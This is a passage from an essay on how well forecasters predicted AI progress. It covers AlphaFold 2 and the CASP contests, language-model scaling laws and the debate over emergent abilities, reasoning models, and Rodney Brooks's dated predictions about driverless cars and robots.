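| AlphaFold 2, each halving of the error counting equally | Pace of 2012–2016 | About 17 | About 15 |

Only the last row passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it uses the kind of scale that AI Impacts prefers for error rates. If the baseline were the flat decade before 2012, the jump could come out at almost any size, because there was so little earlier progress to compare it with. Contact predictions did not improve in 2020, perhaps because the best teams had moved on to predicting distances, so anyone who followed only that measure would have reported a stall in the year of the biggest gain.

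A forecaster who extrapolated from the methods of 2016 and their recent rate of improvement would have predicted a score of about 61 on hard targets in 2020. Including the first AlphaFold after the 2018 results would have raised the forecast to about 72. The actual score was 85.

### Forecasts before and after 2018

Before 2018, few people wrote down when they expected computers to predict protein structures accurately, and nobody seems to have collected those forecasts. The two clearest expectations came from CASP.

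In 2008 the organisers of the CASP structure prediction contest added a category for refining rough models. They expected methods based on patterns in known proteins to reach a limit, and thought atomic accuracy would require simulating the physical forces between atoms. AlphaFold 2 reached that accuracy in 2020 without such a simulation, and no refined model that year came close to it. Dreyfus had similarly been wrong about what chess programs would need to play well.

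The other expectation comes from Moult and colleagues' 2017 report on the previous year's contest. They expected coevolution methods to become increasingly useful as sequencing projects supplied deeper alignments. This forecast followed the proven-mechanisms rule almost exactly, and it correctly anticipated progress but got the reason wrong. In the 2018 round, extra sequences generally had only a modest effect, and deep neural networks accounted for most of the gain. By 2020 the best models' scores on the hardest targets no longer fell when fewer related sequences were available, although DeepMind's larger tests still found some loss of accuracy below about 30 sequences.

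AlQuraishi's December 2018 forecast is the best to score, because he knew the methods and gave a date. He thought the problem might count as solved within four years, meaning that predictions would have the right overall shape. But he warned that the trend might not continue without new ideas, and that waiting would not help, because laboratories were not solving new structures at an increasing rate. DeepMind reached his threshold in two years. In 2020 he recalled that he had privately expected getting the details right to take about another ten years. That estimate would have been about eight years too late, but he had not written it down, and hindsight may have coloured his memory.

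DeepMind's announcement (2020) said the result came "decades" before many people in the field would have predicted. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and AlQuraishi's recollection implies a much smaller forecasting error.

### A break or a convergence

AlQuraishi was sure that AlphaFold 2 was a break from earlier progress. He compared its result to reaching 2020's image-recognition accuracy in 2012, and called AlexNet's win incremental beside it. On some proteins AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90, while the next best prediction scored about 20, no better than chance. Blopig's *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a post from a protein research group at Oxford, describes a whole discipline wondering what had just happened.

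The years before 2020 also support a less dramatic reading. At the end of 2018 Abriata and Dal Peraro, in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, their slides as assessors of the hard targets, were already describing "2 consecutive huge transformations", meaning the 2016 and 2018 rounds. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* treats AlphaFold 2 as the culmination of continuous progress in coevolution and deep learning. Other groups' automatic servers had also caught up with the first AlphaFold by 2020, and by 2021 David Baker's group was reporting accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's. (Baker's group had a considerable advantage, since it knew that the problem could be solved and had heard an outline of how.)

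The disagreement is about what would have happened without DeepMind, and there is some evidence on this. In 2018 AlQuraishi expected the typical error to be about 4 ångströms by 2022. In 2020 he judged that the second-best group was roughly on track to meet that forecast, while AlphaFold 2's median error was already 1.6 ångströms. His forecast from visible methods was therefore fairly accurate for everybody except DeepMind. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that the other entrants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but had split them among many small competing groups.

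If that is right, a better list of mechanisms would not have been enough to forecast AlphaFold 2, because how fast known methods improve depends heavily on who is working on them and how. AlQuraishi had built one of the parts and spent two years working on another, and he still expected the details to take until the late 2020s. In 2018, a forecaster who counted only proven mechanisms would have left out attention, which nobody had shown to be much use on proteins. A forecaster with a looser standard would have included almost everything except the exchange between the two tables, but would still have had to guess that a single well-funded team would put it all together within two years.

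### What AlphaFold 2 left unsolved

AlphaFold 2 predicts the finished shape of a protein but not how the chain folds into it, so some researchers object to calling the "protein folding problem" solved. Part of their objection is a 1968 argument that a chain has too many possible shapes to find the right one unless it follows a specific path. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reject this argument because the chain's energy falls progressively as it folds, which guides it towards the right shape. How proteins fold is still an open question, and AlQuraishi wrote that answering it might take five years or a hundred.

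Proteins that move or have no fixed shape are another difficulty. AlphaFold 2 was trained mostly on crystal structures, in which each protein is held still, so AlQuraishi describes it as predicting crystal structures rather than proteins as they are in a cell. It sometimes predicts several shapes for a flexible region, but there is too little laboratory data on such regions to judge how good these predictions are.

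Most proteins work in groups, called complexes. In 2020 AlQuraishi also predicted that going from single proteins to complexes would be easier than solving single proteins had been, because the remaining work was engineering. The 2022 contest brought a large improvement. But in 2024, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. Most of these groups ran versions of AlphaFold, and they beat its default settings by choosing their input sequences more carefully, generating huge numbers of candidate structures and picking among them.

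In the call for its 2026 round, CASP (2026) wrote that the 2024 results "suggest a performance plateau". It listed predicting the structures of antibodies bound to their targets as a major failure. It also reported trouble with proteins that have few known relatives, such as those from viruses, and with assemblies of more than 1,000 residues. For RNA structures, the new methods were usually no better than classical ones, and both failed badly when no similar structure was known.

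A joint team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places in an international protein structure prediction competition in 2026, including for single proteins and for immune complexes. The Xinhua report *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) attributes this to a system that runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best structure. The report gives rankings without scores, so the team may have won by a small margin on problems that remain mostly unsolved.

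General-purpose AI systems depend on existing data too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how well coding agents, language models that write and run their own programs, predict protein structures from sequences. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of known sequences and structures, and much worse without it. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

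A forecaster who treated AlphaFold 2 as the proven mechanism in 2020 and expected equally fast progress on protein complexes would have predicted success too early. Two years earlier, forecasters who relied on proven mechanisms had expected success on single proteins to come later than it did.

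## Language models

Unlike forecasters of progress on protein structures, forecasters of language models did not know which tasks the models would be able to do. Researchers had published the mechanism and could measure how steadily it improved, but hardly anybody predicted that models trained only to continue a piece of text would be able to add numbers, write computer programs and answer exam questions.

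### Predicting the next word

A language model is a neural network, now nearly always a transformer, that predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training it takes four steps.

1. Feed the network the beginning of a passage from a book or web page.
2. The network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain about 50,000 of them.
3. Look up the token that really came next, and use backpropagation to shift the weights so that this token would have had a slightly higher probability.
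4. Repeat with billions of tokens.

The text needs no labels, because it already contains the right answers. The prediction error, or *loss*, is the average of −ln(p) over a large amount of text, where p is the probability the network gave to the right token. A model that typically gives the right token a 10 per cent chance has a loss of about 2.3, and one that typically gives it a 20 per cent chance has a loss of about 1.6.

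A person uses the finished model by typing some text, called the *prompt*. The model picks a likely next token, software adds it to the prompt, and the process repeats.

Predicting text well can require almost any kind of knowledge. Predicting what follows "The capital of Mongolia is" takes geography, and predicting what follows "348 + 275 =" takes arithmetic. But this doesn't prove that a network will learn arithmetic, since it could lower its loss in thousands of easier ways first.

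OpenAI trained its first model of this kind, GPT, in 2018, using eight graphics processors for a month. According to *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), GPT-2 had about ten times as many *parameters* (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) as GPT and ten times the data, and could write long, coherent passages. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

### What AI could do in 2016

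In November 2016, Andrew Ng led about 1,200 people working on AI at the Chinese company Baidu. *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016), published in the *Harvard Business Review*, said that almost all recent progress in AI came from software that takes an input A and quickly produces a simple response B. For example, a photo tagger takes a picture and marks whether it shows people. Ng's rule of thumb was that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon.

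Critics of cautious forecasting often cite Ng's table of examples. Erdil points out that it omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. But Ng was writing about "right now" and allowed that a breakthrough might lead to higher levels of intelligence, so the table was a fair list of what AI could do at the time. It becomes a bad forecast only if someone assumes that AI in 2025 will just do the same things better.

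Next-word prediction also fits Ng's description, with the text so far as A and the next word as B. Ng called the need for huge amounts of labelled data the method's "Achilles' heel", but in ordinary text the next word serves as the label. Guessing a next word passes the one-second test too. A reader applying the rule in 2016 could have listed next-word prediction as something AI could do and still had no reason to think that thousands of such guesses in a row could produce a working program.

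The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb made a similar forecast in *Prediction Machines* (2018), which described AI as cheap prediction. Erdil says that generative AI, which produces text and images, overturned this view. That seems half right, because a language model is literally a prediction machine, and the book expected cheap prediction to turn up in "surprising new places". But a manager whom the book led to expect better sales forecasts had little chance of working out that a good enough text predictor could also draft the sales report.

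### Winograd schemas

In the early 2010s, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge, a test designed to require common sense. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) defines a Winograd schema as a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain an ambiguous pronoun, which refers to something different in each. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. People find this easy, and it seems to require the sort of knowledge about sizes that Bar-Hillel thought no program could have. Guessing gives the right answer about half the time.

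The official contest took place in July 2016. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers' page, records four entrants and a best score of 58 per cent on 60 related pronoun problems, too low for a prize. Soon afterwards, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attended a conference panel where well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that machines as capable as people were very far off. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky describes asking the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. Two answered hesitantly. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them. The other was "quite confident" that scores on Winograd schemas, then between 50 and 60 per cent, would not reach 80 or 90 per cent whatever techniques people used.

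| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Best entry in the official contest | 58% |
| 2017 | A result that Yudkowsky mentions | Up to 70% |
| June 2018 | Language models from Google researchers | 64% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 71% |
| Later in 2019 | Language models with extra training on similar problems | Over 90% |

The sets of problems differed, so the lower score in 2018 doesn't mean that systems got worse. Google's researchers used next-word prediction directly. They replaced "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and chose the sentence to which the model assigned the higher probability.

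Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017 that the forecaster had a year left, so the two years ran out in late 2018 or early 2019. The forecast was correct, though scores passed 90 per cent within about a year after the deadline. It was also bolder than a forecast from proven mechanisms, because it covered techniques nobody had invented yet. Yudkowsky thought the silence was more significant than the answers, because people who could confidently rule out something for decades should have had plenty of examples ready for the next two years.

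Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 33 per cent chance of significant progress on the test in *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016), a question that stayed open until February 2018. On a later question, from Anthony (2018), *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, they estimated 88.7. The site resolved both questions as ambiguous, so the forecasts can't be scored for accuracy.

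By 2019 researchers doubted that high scores on the Winograd Schema Challenge showed common sense. MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language* describes a replacement called WinoGrande, with 44,000 problems of the same type. Its makers threw out any problem that simple word associations could solve. The best systems at first scored between 59 and 79 per cent, compared with 94 for people. GPT-4 scored 87.5 in 2023. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), co-written by some of the original contest's organisers, concludes that the schemas were not a good test of intelligence. The experts correctly judged that machines lacked common sense, but their assumption that a machine would need it to pass was wrong.

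### Scaling laws

By early 2020 researchers could predict how much better a larger language model would be at its training task. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. They found that with plenty of data the loss L follows a simple formula,

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13 in their tests. The loss falls in the same way with the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and with the amount of computation, with an exponent of 0.050. These exponents are small. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5 per cent. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, or about a million times as much computation. But the curves were remarkably smooth over many orders of magnitude,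 with no sign of bending at the top.

A forecaster could have used the formula in January 2020 to predict roughly how GPT-3 would compare with GPT-2. It gives a loss of 2.3 for GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and 1.6 for GPT-3's 175 billion, which means the typical probability of the right next token should double, from about 10 per cent to about 20 per cent. The predicted loss gives no indication that GPT-3 would be able to do three-digit addition.

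Later work corrected the formula, most importantly on how to divide computation between model size and training text. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, where D is the number of tokens in the training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using additional computation mostly to enlarge the model. With 100 times the computation, their exponents imply a model about 29 times larger and only about 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and text should grow equally, by ten times each in this example.

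They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times the text. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher across a large range of tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the earlier mistake to extrapolating from the early part of training runs, and gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter, where GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers often train small models on far more text because they are cheaper to run.

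Another correction adds a floor. Text is not perfectly predictable, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the law as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α),

where C is the model's size, its data or its computation, L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. The book treats such a law as a local fit to measurements and warns that its slope can change from one setting to another. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported implausibly narrow margins of error for one of their three methods, though a corrected fit supported the main result.

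The scaling laws are probably the best example of step 2 of the proven-mechanisms rule working as intended. Developers measured how a known method improved, projected further improvement and got roughly what they projected. The mistake about budgets made the forecasts too pessimistic, because the same computation could train a better model than Kaplan and colleagues thought.

### Two views of scaling in 2020

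While OpenAI was finishing GPT-3, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to imitate two people's messages. It could pass for one of them in small talk, but it could not help when the other asked how to fend off an attacking bear with sticks, because it had never seen a bear or a stick.

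"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) reports in an appendix that GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and argues that the problem is beyond any pure language model. GPT-3 came out within weeks and answered nearly all two-digit additions correctly, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. This doesn't refute the paper's main argument, that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, since a philosopher can still deny that GPT-3 knows what a number is. But it does refute the forecast drawn from that argument, and people deciding what to prepare for mostly need the forecast.

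GPT-3's developers made a milder mistake of the same kind. The model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They suggested that the cause might be its design or its training task, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that Google's PaLM later beat chance without the proposed changes when it had 540 billion parameters, although a smaller version with 62 billion had failed.

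In 2020 Gwern made the opposite forecast. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that once researchers have a general network design that keeps improving with size, they can train ever larger versions. It predicts that more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so much data. Many researchers at the time thought further progress would need new ideas about reasoning or memory.

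Gwern got the direction right by taking the loose version of the rule to its limit. But the forecast didn't specify which abilities would arrive at which size, and abilities depend on more than size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while two models over twice its size did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. They also note that human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter OpenAI model, trained on people's ratings of its answers, to much larger models.

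### Did the abilities really appear suddenly?

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains how a smooth loss can hide abrupt changes in particular skills. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is easier to predict than any one skill, just as seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Each skill is also a tiny part of that average. If one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a sum, a model that goes from guessing these digits at random to getting them all right lowers its average loss by about 0.000002, too little to notice.

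Their clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with under 6 billion parameters were right less than 1 per cent of the time, the 13-billion-parameter version 8 per cent, and the full model 80 per cent. Versions of Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams where guessing would score 25 per cent, while the full model scored 60 per cent.

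Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. An ability could appear at different sizes in different model families. On the same arithmetic problems, GPT-3 improved sharply at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose a task has a five-digit answer and a model has probability p of getting each digit right. If the digits are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^5.

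| Chance of getting each digit right | Digits wrong, on average | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 98% | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column improves steadily, while the last column stays low for a long time and then rises sharply. Anyone who plots only the last column will report a sudden new ability.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way models are scored. When the GPT-3 family's arithmetic was scored by the number of wrong digits, it improved smoothly with model size. With many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance, which a short test can miss because it can't tell an accuracy of 0.1 per cent from zero. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared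 under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced a jump deliberately, using simple networks trained to compress and rebuild images. The error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

The addition results above roughly fit their account. If each answer has three independent digits, accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22, 43 and 93 per cent, which rise fairly evenly with the logarithm of the model's size.

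Wei defended the original claim in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. People who ask for 15 + 23 want 38, Wei argued, and partial credit for 37 is of little use to them. Wei also argued that nobody had shown that a smooth measure on small models could predict when a larger one would start giving exact answers. On some tasks even the smooth measure had a kink, and on others performance got worse over several sizes before it suddenly improved, which the p^5 argument can't explain. According to Wei, developers could predict GPT-4's loss from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation, but could not predict some other behaviours even from models trained with half its computation. Outside researchers interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* made similar points. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps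 remain with continuous measures, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports such jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues had claimed only that some published emergent abilities were artefacts, not that such abilities never occur. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured how closely the result on each question correlated with training computation. When the result was the probability a model gave the correct answer among all possible text, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions on one science benchmark. When they compared the correct answer only with the other options, the share fell to 40 per cent, and it fell further when they scored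 answers only as right or wrong.

Wrong answers become more probable too. A small model might give the right option a probability of 3 per cent and a tempting wrong one 2 per cent, while a larger model gives them 10 and 12. The larger model's loss on the right answer is much lower, but it chooses the wrong one. Switching to the Brier score, a continuous measure, did not restore the lost predictability, so smoother scoring can remove a jump from a graph without making the next model easier to forecast.

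Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo therefore have the stronger argument about what happens inside the models, since most of the published jumps can be explained without a sudden internal change. Wei has the stronger argument about forecasting. To predict addition in 2019, a forecaster would have had to think of testing it, score small models digit by digit, and convert those scores into expected accuracy on whole answers. Thinking of the test is the hardest step, and no scoring rule helps with it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, note that some researchers call an ability emergent because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. An ability that is emergent in this weaker sense can surprise people even if performance improves smoothly. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the 2023 paper, also titled *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models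 a Mirage?*, recalls that GPT-3 shocked nearly everybody who had dismissed simple scaling, even though it only continued the existing trend.

### Were reasoning models a new mechanism?

Larger models had become much better at most tasks by 2023, but they still tended to fail at long chains of reasoning. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, while OpenAI's previous model had averaged 12 per cent. Projecting the scaling laws would not have predicted this gain, because they relate loss to the computation used in training, and o1 also gained from the computation it used to reason in writing before each answer.

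OpenAI did not publish the full recipe, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar one in January 2025.

1. Give a trained language model problems whose answers software can check, and have it write many attempted solutions to each.
2. Check the final answers.
3. Adjust the weights to make the successful solutions more likely, and repeat.

Over many rounds the model learns to write longer solutions, try different approaches and go back over its mistakes. In DeepSeek's experiment, which used no worked examples from people, this raised the score on the same exam from about 16 per cent to 71 per cent.

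Most of the parts were several years old. DeepMind had improved AlphaGo's first network through trial and error, using a checkable result. In 2021 OpenAI researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each school maths problem and used a second model to choose the best, which helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Wei and colleagues' 2022 list includes *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the prompt leads the model to write intermediate steps, and a method that samples several chains and takes the most common answer. So forecasters using the loose version of the rule had everything they needed by the end of 2022, as they had for Go in 2014. This combination was easier to guess than the one for Go because its parts had already worked on the same kind of problem.

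Whether a forecast based strictly on proven mechanisms would have missed these gains depends on how narrowly the forecaster describes the mechanism. Having models write out their steps had raised maths scores by 2022, so that counted as proven. But nobody had publicly shown that trial-and-error training on long solutions would produce gains this large, and a strict forecaster would have projected the modest gains from prompting.

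Chain-of-thought prompting also shows that whether a mechanism counts as "demonstrated" can depend on the size of the model tested. Wei and colleagues report that it beat direct answers only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models did worse with it, probably because their own reasoning steps misled them. A careful researcher who tested the idea on a small model in 2019 would have found that it failed and left it out of a forecast. Similarly, training models to follow written instructions hurt those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped at around 100 billion, although other researchers soon got it to work in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. Forecasters who project a mechanism to larger models therefore also have to ask which failed ideas might work at that size, and hardly anyone keeps a list of those ideas.

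Reasoning models are therefore best described as a new combination of proven parts, one of which worked only because developers had scaled up the old mechanism. Erdil cites their effect on mathematics as a reason to expect many such jumps over the next decade. Reasoning models are good evidence that a forecaster should allow for combinations, but weaker evidence for jumps from ideas that nobody has had yet, since researchers had published the main ideas behind them at least two years earlier.

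## Driverless cars, radiology and robots

Enthusiasts were wrong about driverless cars, radiology and household robots, whereas people who forecast only from proven mechanisms expected too little in Go, translation, protein structure and language. Cautious forecasts are also easier to check here than usual, because one sceptic published dated predictions and has reviewed them in public every year since.

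### Brooks's dated predictions

The sceptic, Rodney Brooks, co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and used to run the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about driverless cars, AI and robots, and space travel. He explained in *My Dated Predictions* (2018) that he had noticed people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone proves the concept.

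Each prediction has one of three labels. "BY 2027" means the event will happen by that year. "NET 2027" means no earlier than 2027, so the prediction is right if 2026 ends without the event. "NIML", or "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050, by which time he will be 95.

A no-earlier-than date sets a ceiling on progress, the reverse of a floor forecast. A surprise invention can prove it wrong, so the proven-mechanisms rule gives the least support to claims like Brooks's. But such a forecast is also correct if the event never happens. Brooks predicted that no motorway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and none did, because nobody was working on the idea. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) asked whether he deserved credit for that and marked the prediction as too optimistic.

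The sample below gives the outcomes as Brooks reported them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) and in a mid-year review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

| Prediction made in January 2018 | Date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Five cities in 2025, with five more promised for 2026 |
| A driverless taxi in part of one major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | NET 2032 | A service much like this in San Francisco by 2024 |
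| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | NET 2026 | None |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | A few laboratory demonstrations of single tasks |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
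| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Language models, according to Brooks |
| Popular press stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Met, according to Brooks |

People can be slow to adopt a technology that already works, as electric cars show. In 2018 some enthusiasts took offence at Brooks's pessimism about them, but he now thinks the date he predicted was wildly optimistic. Electric cars made up 1.7 per cent of US sales in 2020. Their share reached a record 10.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, but only because buyers were hurrying to claim a tax credit that was about to end. In Norway, where the government taxes petrol cars heavily, the share was 89 per cent in 2024. Policy evidently mattered a great deal, and a forecaster who looked only at batteries and motors would have learned little about when people would buy electric cars.

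### Cars promised for 2020

In 2017 Brooks collected predictions by car and technology executives about when driverless cars would arrive. By his count, 18 of the 20 predictions on his current list were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. Audi had promised full autonomy by 2017, and Jaguar Land Rover by 2024. In April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee doubted it, and Brooks reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021) that Tesla had no robotaxis in service at the end of 2020.

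The executives were forecasting from a proven mechanism too. A car had driven itself on a motorway near Munich by 1987. In 2007 driverless cars competed in an urban race run by the US military's research agency, and in 2012 Brooks himself rode in a Google car that drove on a Californian freeway and returned safely. Even under the strict version of the rule, a forecaster in 2017 would have listed driverless cars. Brooks and the executives disagreed about how long it takes to turn a working demonstration into a service, much as Simon and Dreyfus had started from the same programs and disagreed about how far those programs would improve. Brooks's forecast was better because of his estimate of the delay, not because of the rule.

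Brooks's 2018 estimate that driverless taxis would reach 50 cities "no earlier than 2028" has held up well. Waymo, which Google's parent company owns, ran its service in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and promised to double the number of cities in 2026. If it keeps doubling every year, it will reach 20 cities at the end of 2027 and 50 in the spring of 2029, a little over a year after Brooks's earliest date. He marked the prediction correct in mid-2026, 18 months before 2028, although by then he had relaxed it to include cars that get remote help from people.

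Two of Waymo's rivals gave up. In December 2020, Uber handed over its driverless-car division along with $400 million in cash. General Motors closed its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, after nearly a decade and $10 billion.

### Whether Waymo's cars are driverless

Brooks looks most clearly wrong about driverless taxis. He predicted that before 2032 none would pick people up and drop them off where they liked, even in part of one city. Waymo was offering something very like that in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks (2025) introduced a new grade for this, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking it as a miss. The grade covers achievements that look like the one he had ruled out but depend on people behind the scenes.

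Critics think this lets him off too easily. On the forum Hacker News, sashank_1509 (2025) complained that the bar was so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it. Brooks's own notes partly support this. In January 2019 he defined a driverless taxi as one with no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". Two years later he applied a stricter test, ruling out Waymo's service near Phoenix because it had "remote overseers".

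Another commenter in the same discussion proposed a better test. If a person has to step in every mile or two, the cars aren't really driving themselves, but if it happens only every 20 to 100 miles, they are, and Brooks was wrong. Brooks had cited reports of one intervention every one to two miles, and a year later he put the rate at one every few miles.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives figures that allow a rough estimate of how often its cars need help. In February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which together drove over four million miles a week. That is 11,760 assistant-hours a week, or about 340 miles per assistant-hour. At one intervention a mile, each assistant would get a new request every 11 seconds, day and night, which is hard to believe. If a request takes a minute and assistants are busy half the time, the rate is one request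 every 11 miles, or roughly one per ride. Both of those assumptions are guesses, but almost any reasonable figures put Waymo well above one mile per intervention and possibly below 20.

The assistants only answer questions or suggest a path, and the car's software does the driving. In the ordinary sense of "driverless taxi service," then, Brooks's predicted date for the first one was about eight years too late, though passengers still can't always choose exactly where to get out.

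He is right that the remote workers matter, because they limit how far the service can grow and how well it copes with disruptions. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm, and the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Waymo also pays gig workers around 20 dollars a time for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

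In March 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a report accusing driverless car companies of "a stunning lack of transparency" about their remote staff. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo is the only one with assistants overseas, and about half of them work in the Philippines.

### Brooks's predictions about AI

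Brooks's forecasts about software are much less convincing than those about cars. In 2018 he predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that papers about it had already been published. He reasoned that AI had always had a next big thing. Language models were widely accepted as the next big thing in 2023, and their central design, the transformer, dates from a paper of June 2017. Brooks counts the prediction as correct, but admits he was lucky with the year and had no idea it would be language models. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be a combination of neural networks and explicit rules.

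Sashank_1509 objects that language models are deep learning on a larger scale, so nothing has yet come after it. Brooks had already made a similar point in January 2022, when he noted that all the candidates, including transformers, derived from deep learning. If that was all he got, he wrote, he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade on this prediction". He later gave himself a good grade. He did foresee roughly when AI would change a great deal, but the condition about published papers was weak. Researchers had published on neural networks for images, Go and translation years before they took over those fields, so almost any successor would have met it.

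He graded another of his predictions generously. He had predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. In January 2021 he declared this met, mainly because of an article in *The Economist* about AI's limitations. Saying that a technology has limits is a much weaker claim than saying that its era is over, and the era of deep learning was not over.

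The same review includes two judgements that Brooks never put in his tables, so they don't count against his score. He compared GPT-3 to a ouija board and wrote that its ramblings would keep it out of "any serious product". A reader objected in the comments that GPT-3 could do arithmetic and solve Winograd schemas without specific training on either. ChatGPT, built on a later version of the same model, came out less than two years later. Brooks also wrote that nobody could tell AlphaFold's good predictions from its bad ones without already knowing the answer, although AlphaFold 2 estimates the reliability of each part of a structure it predicts.

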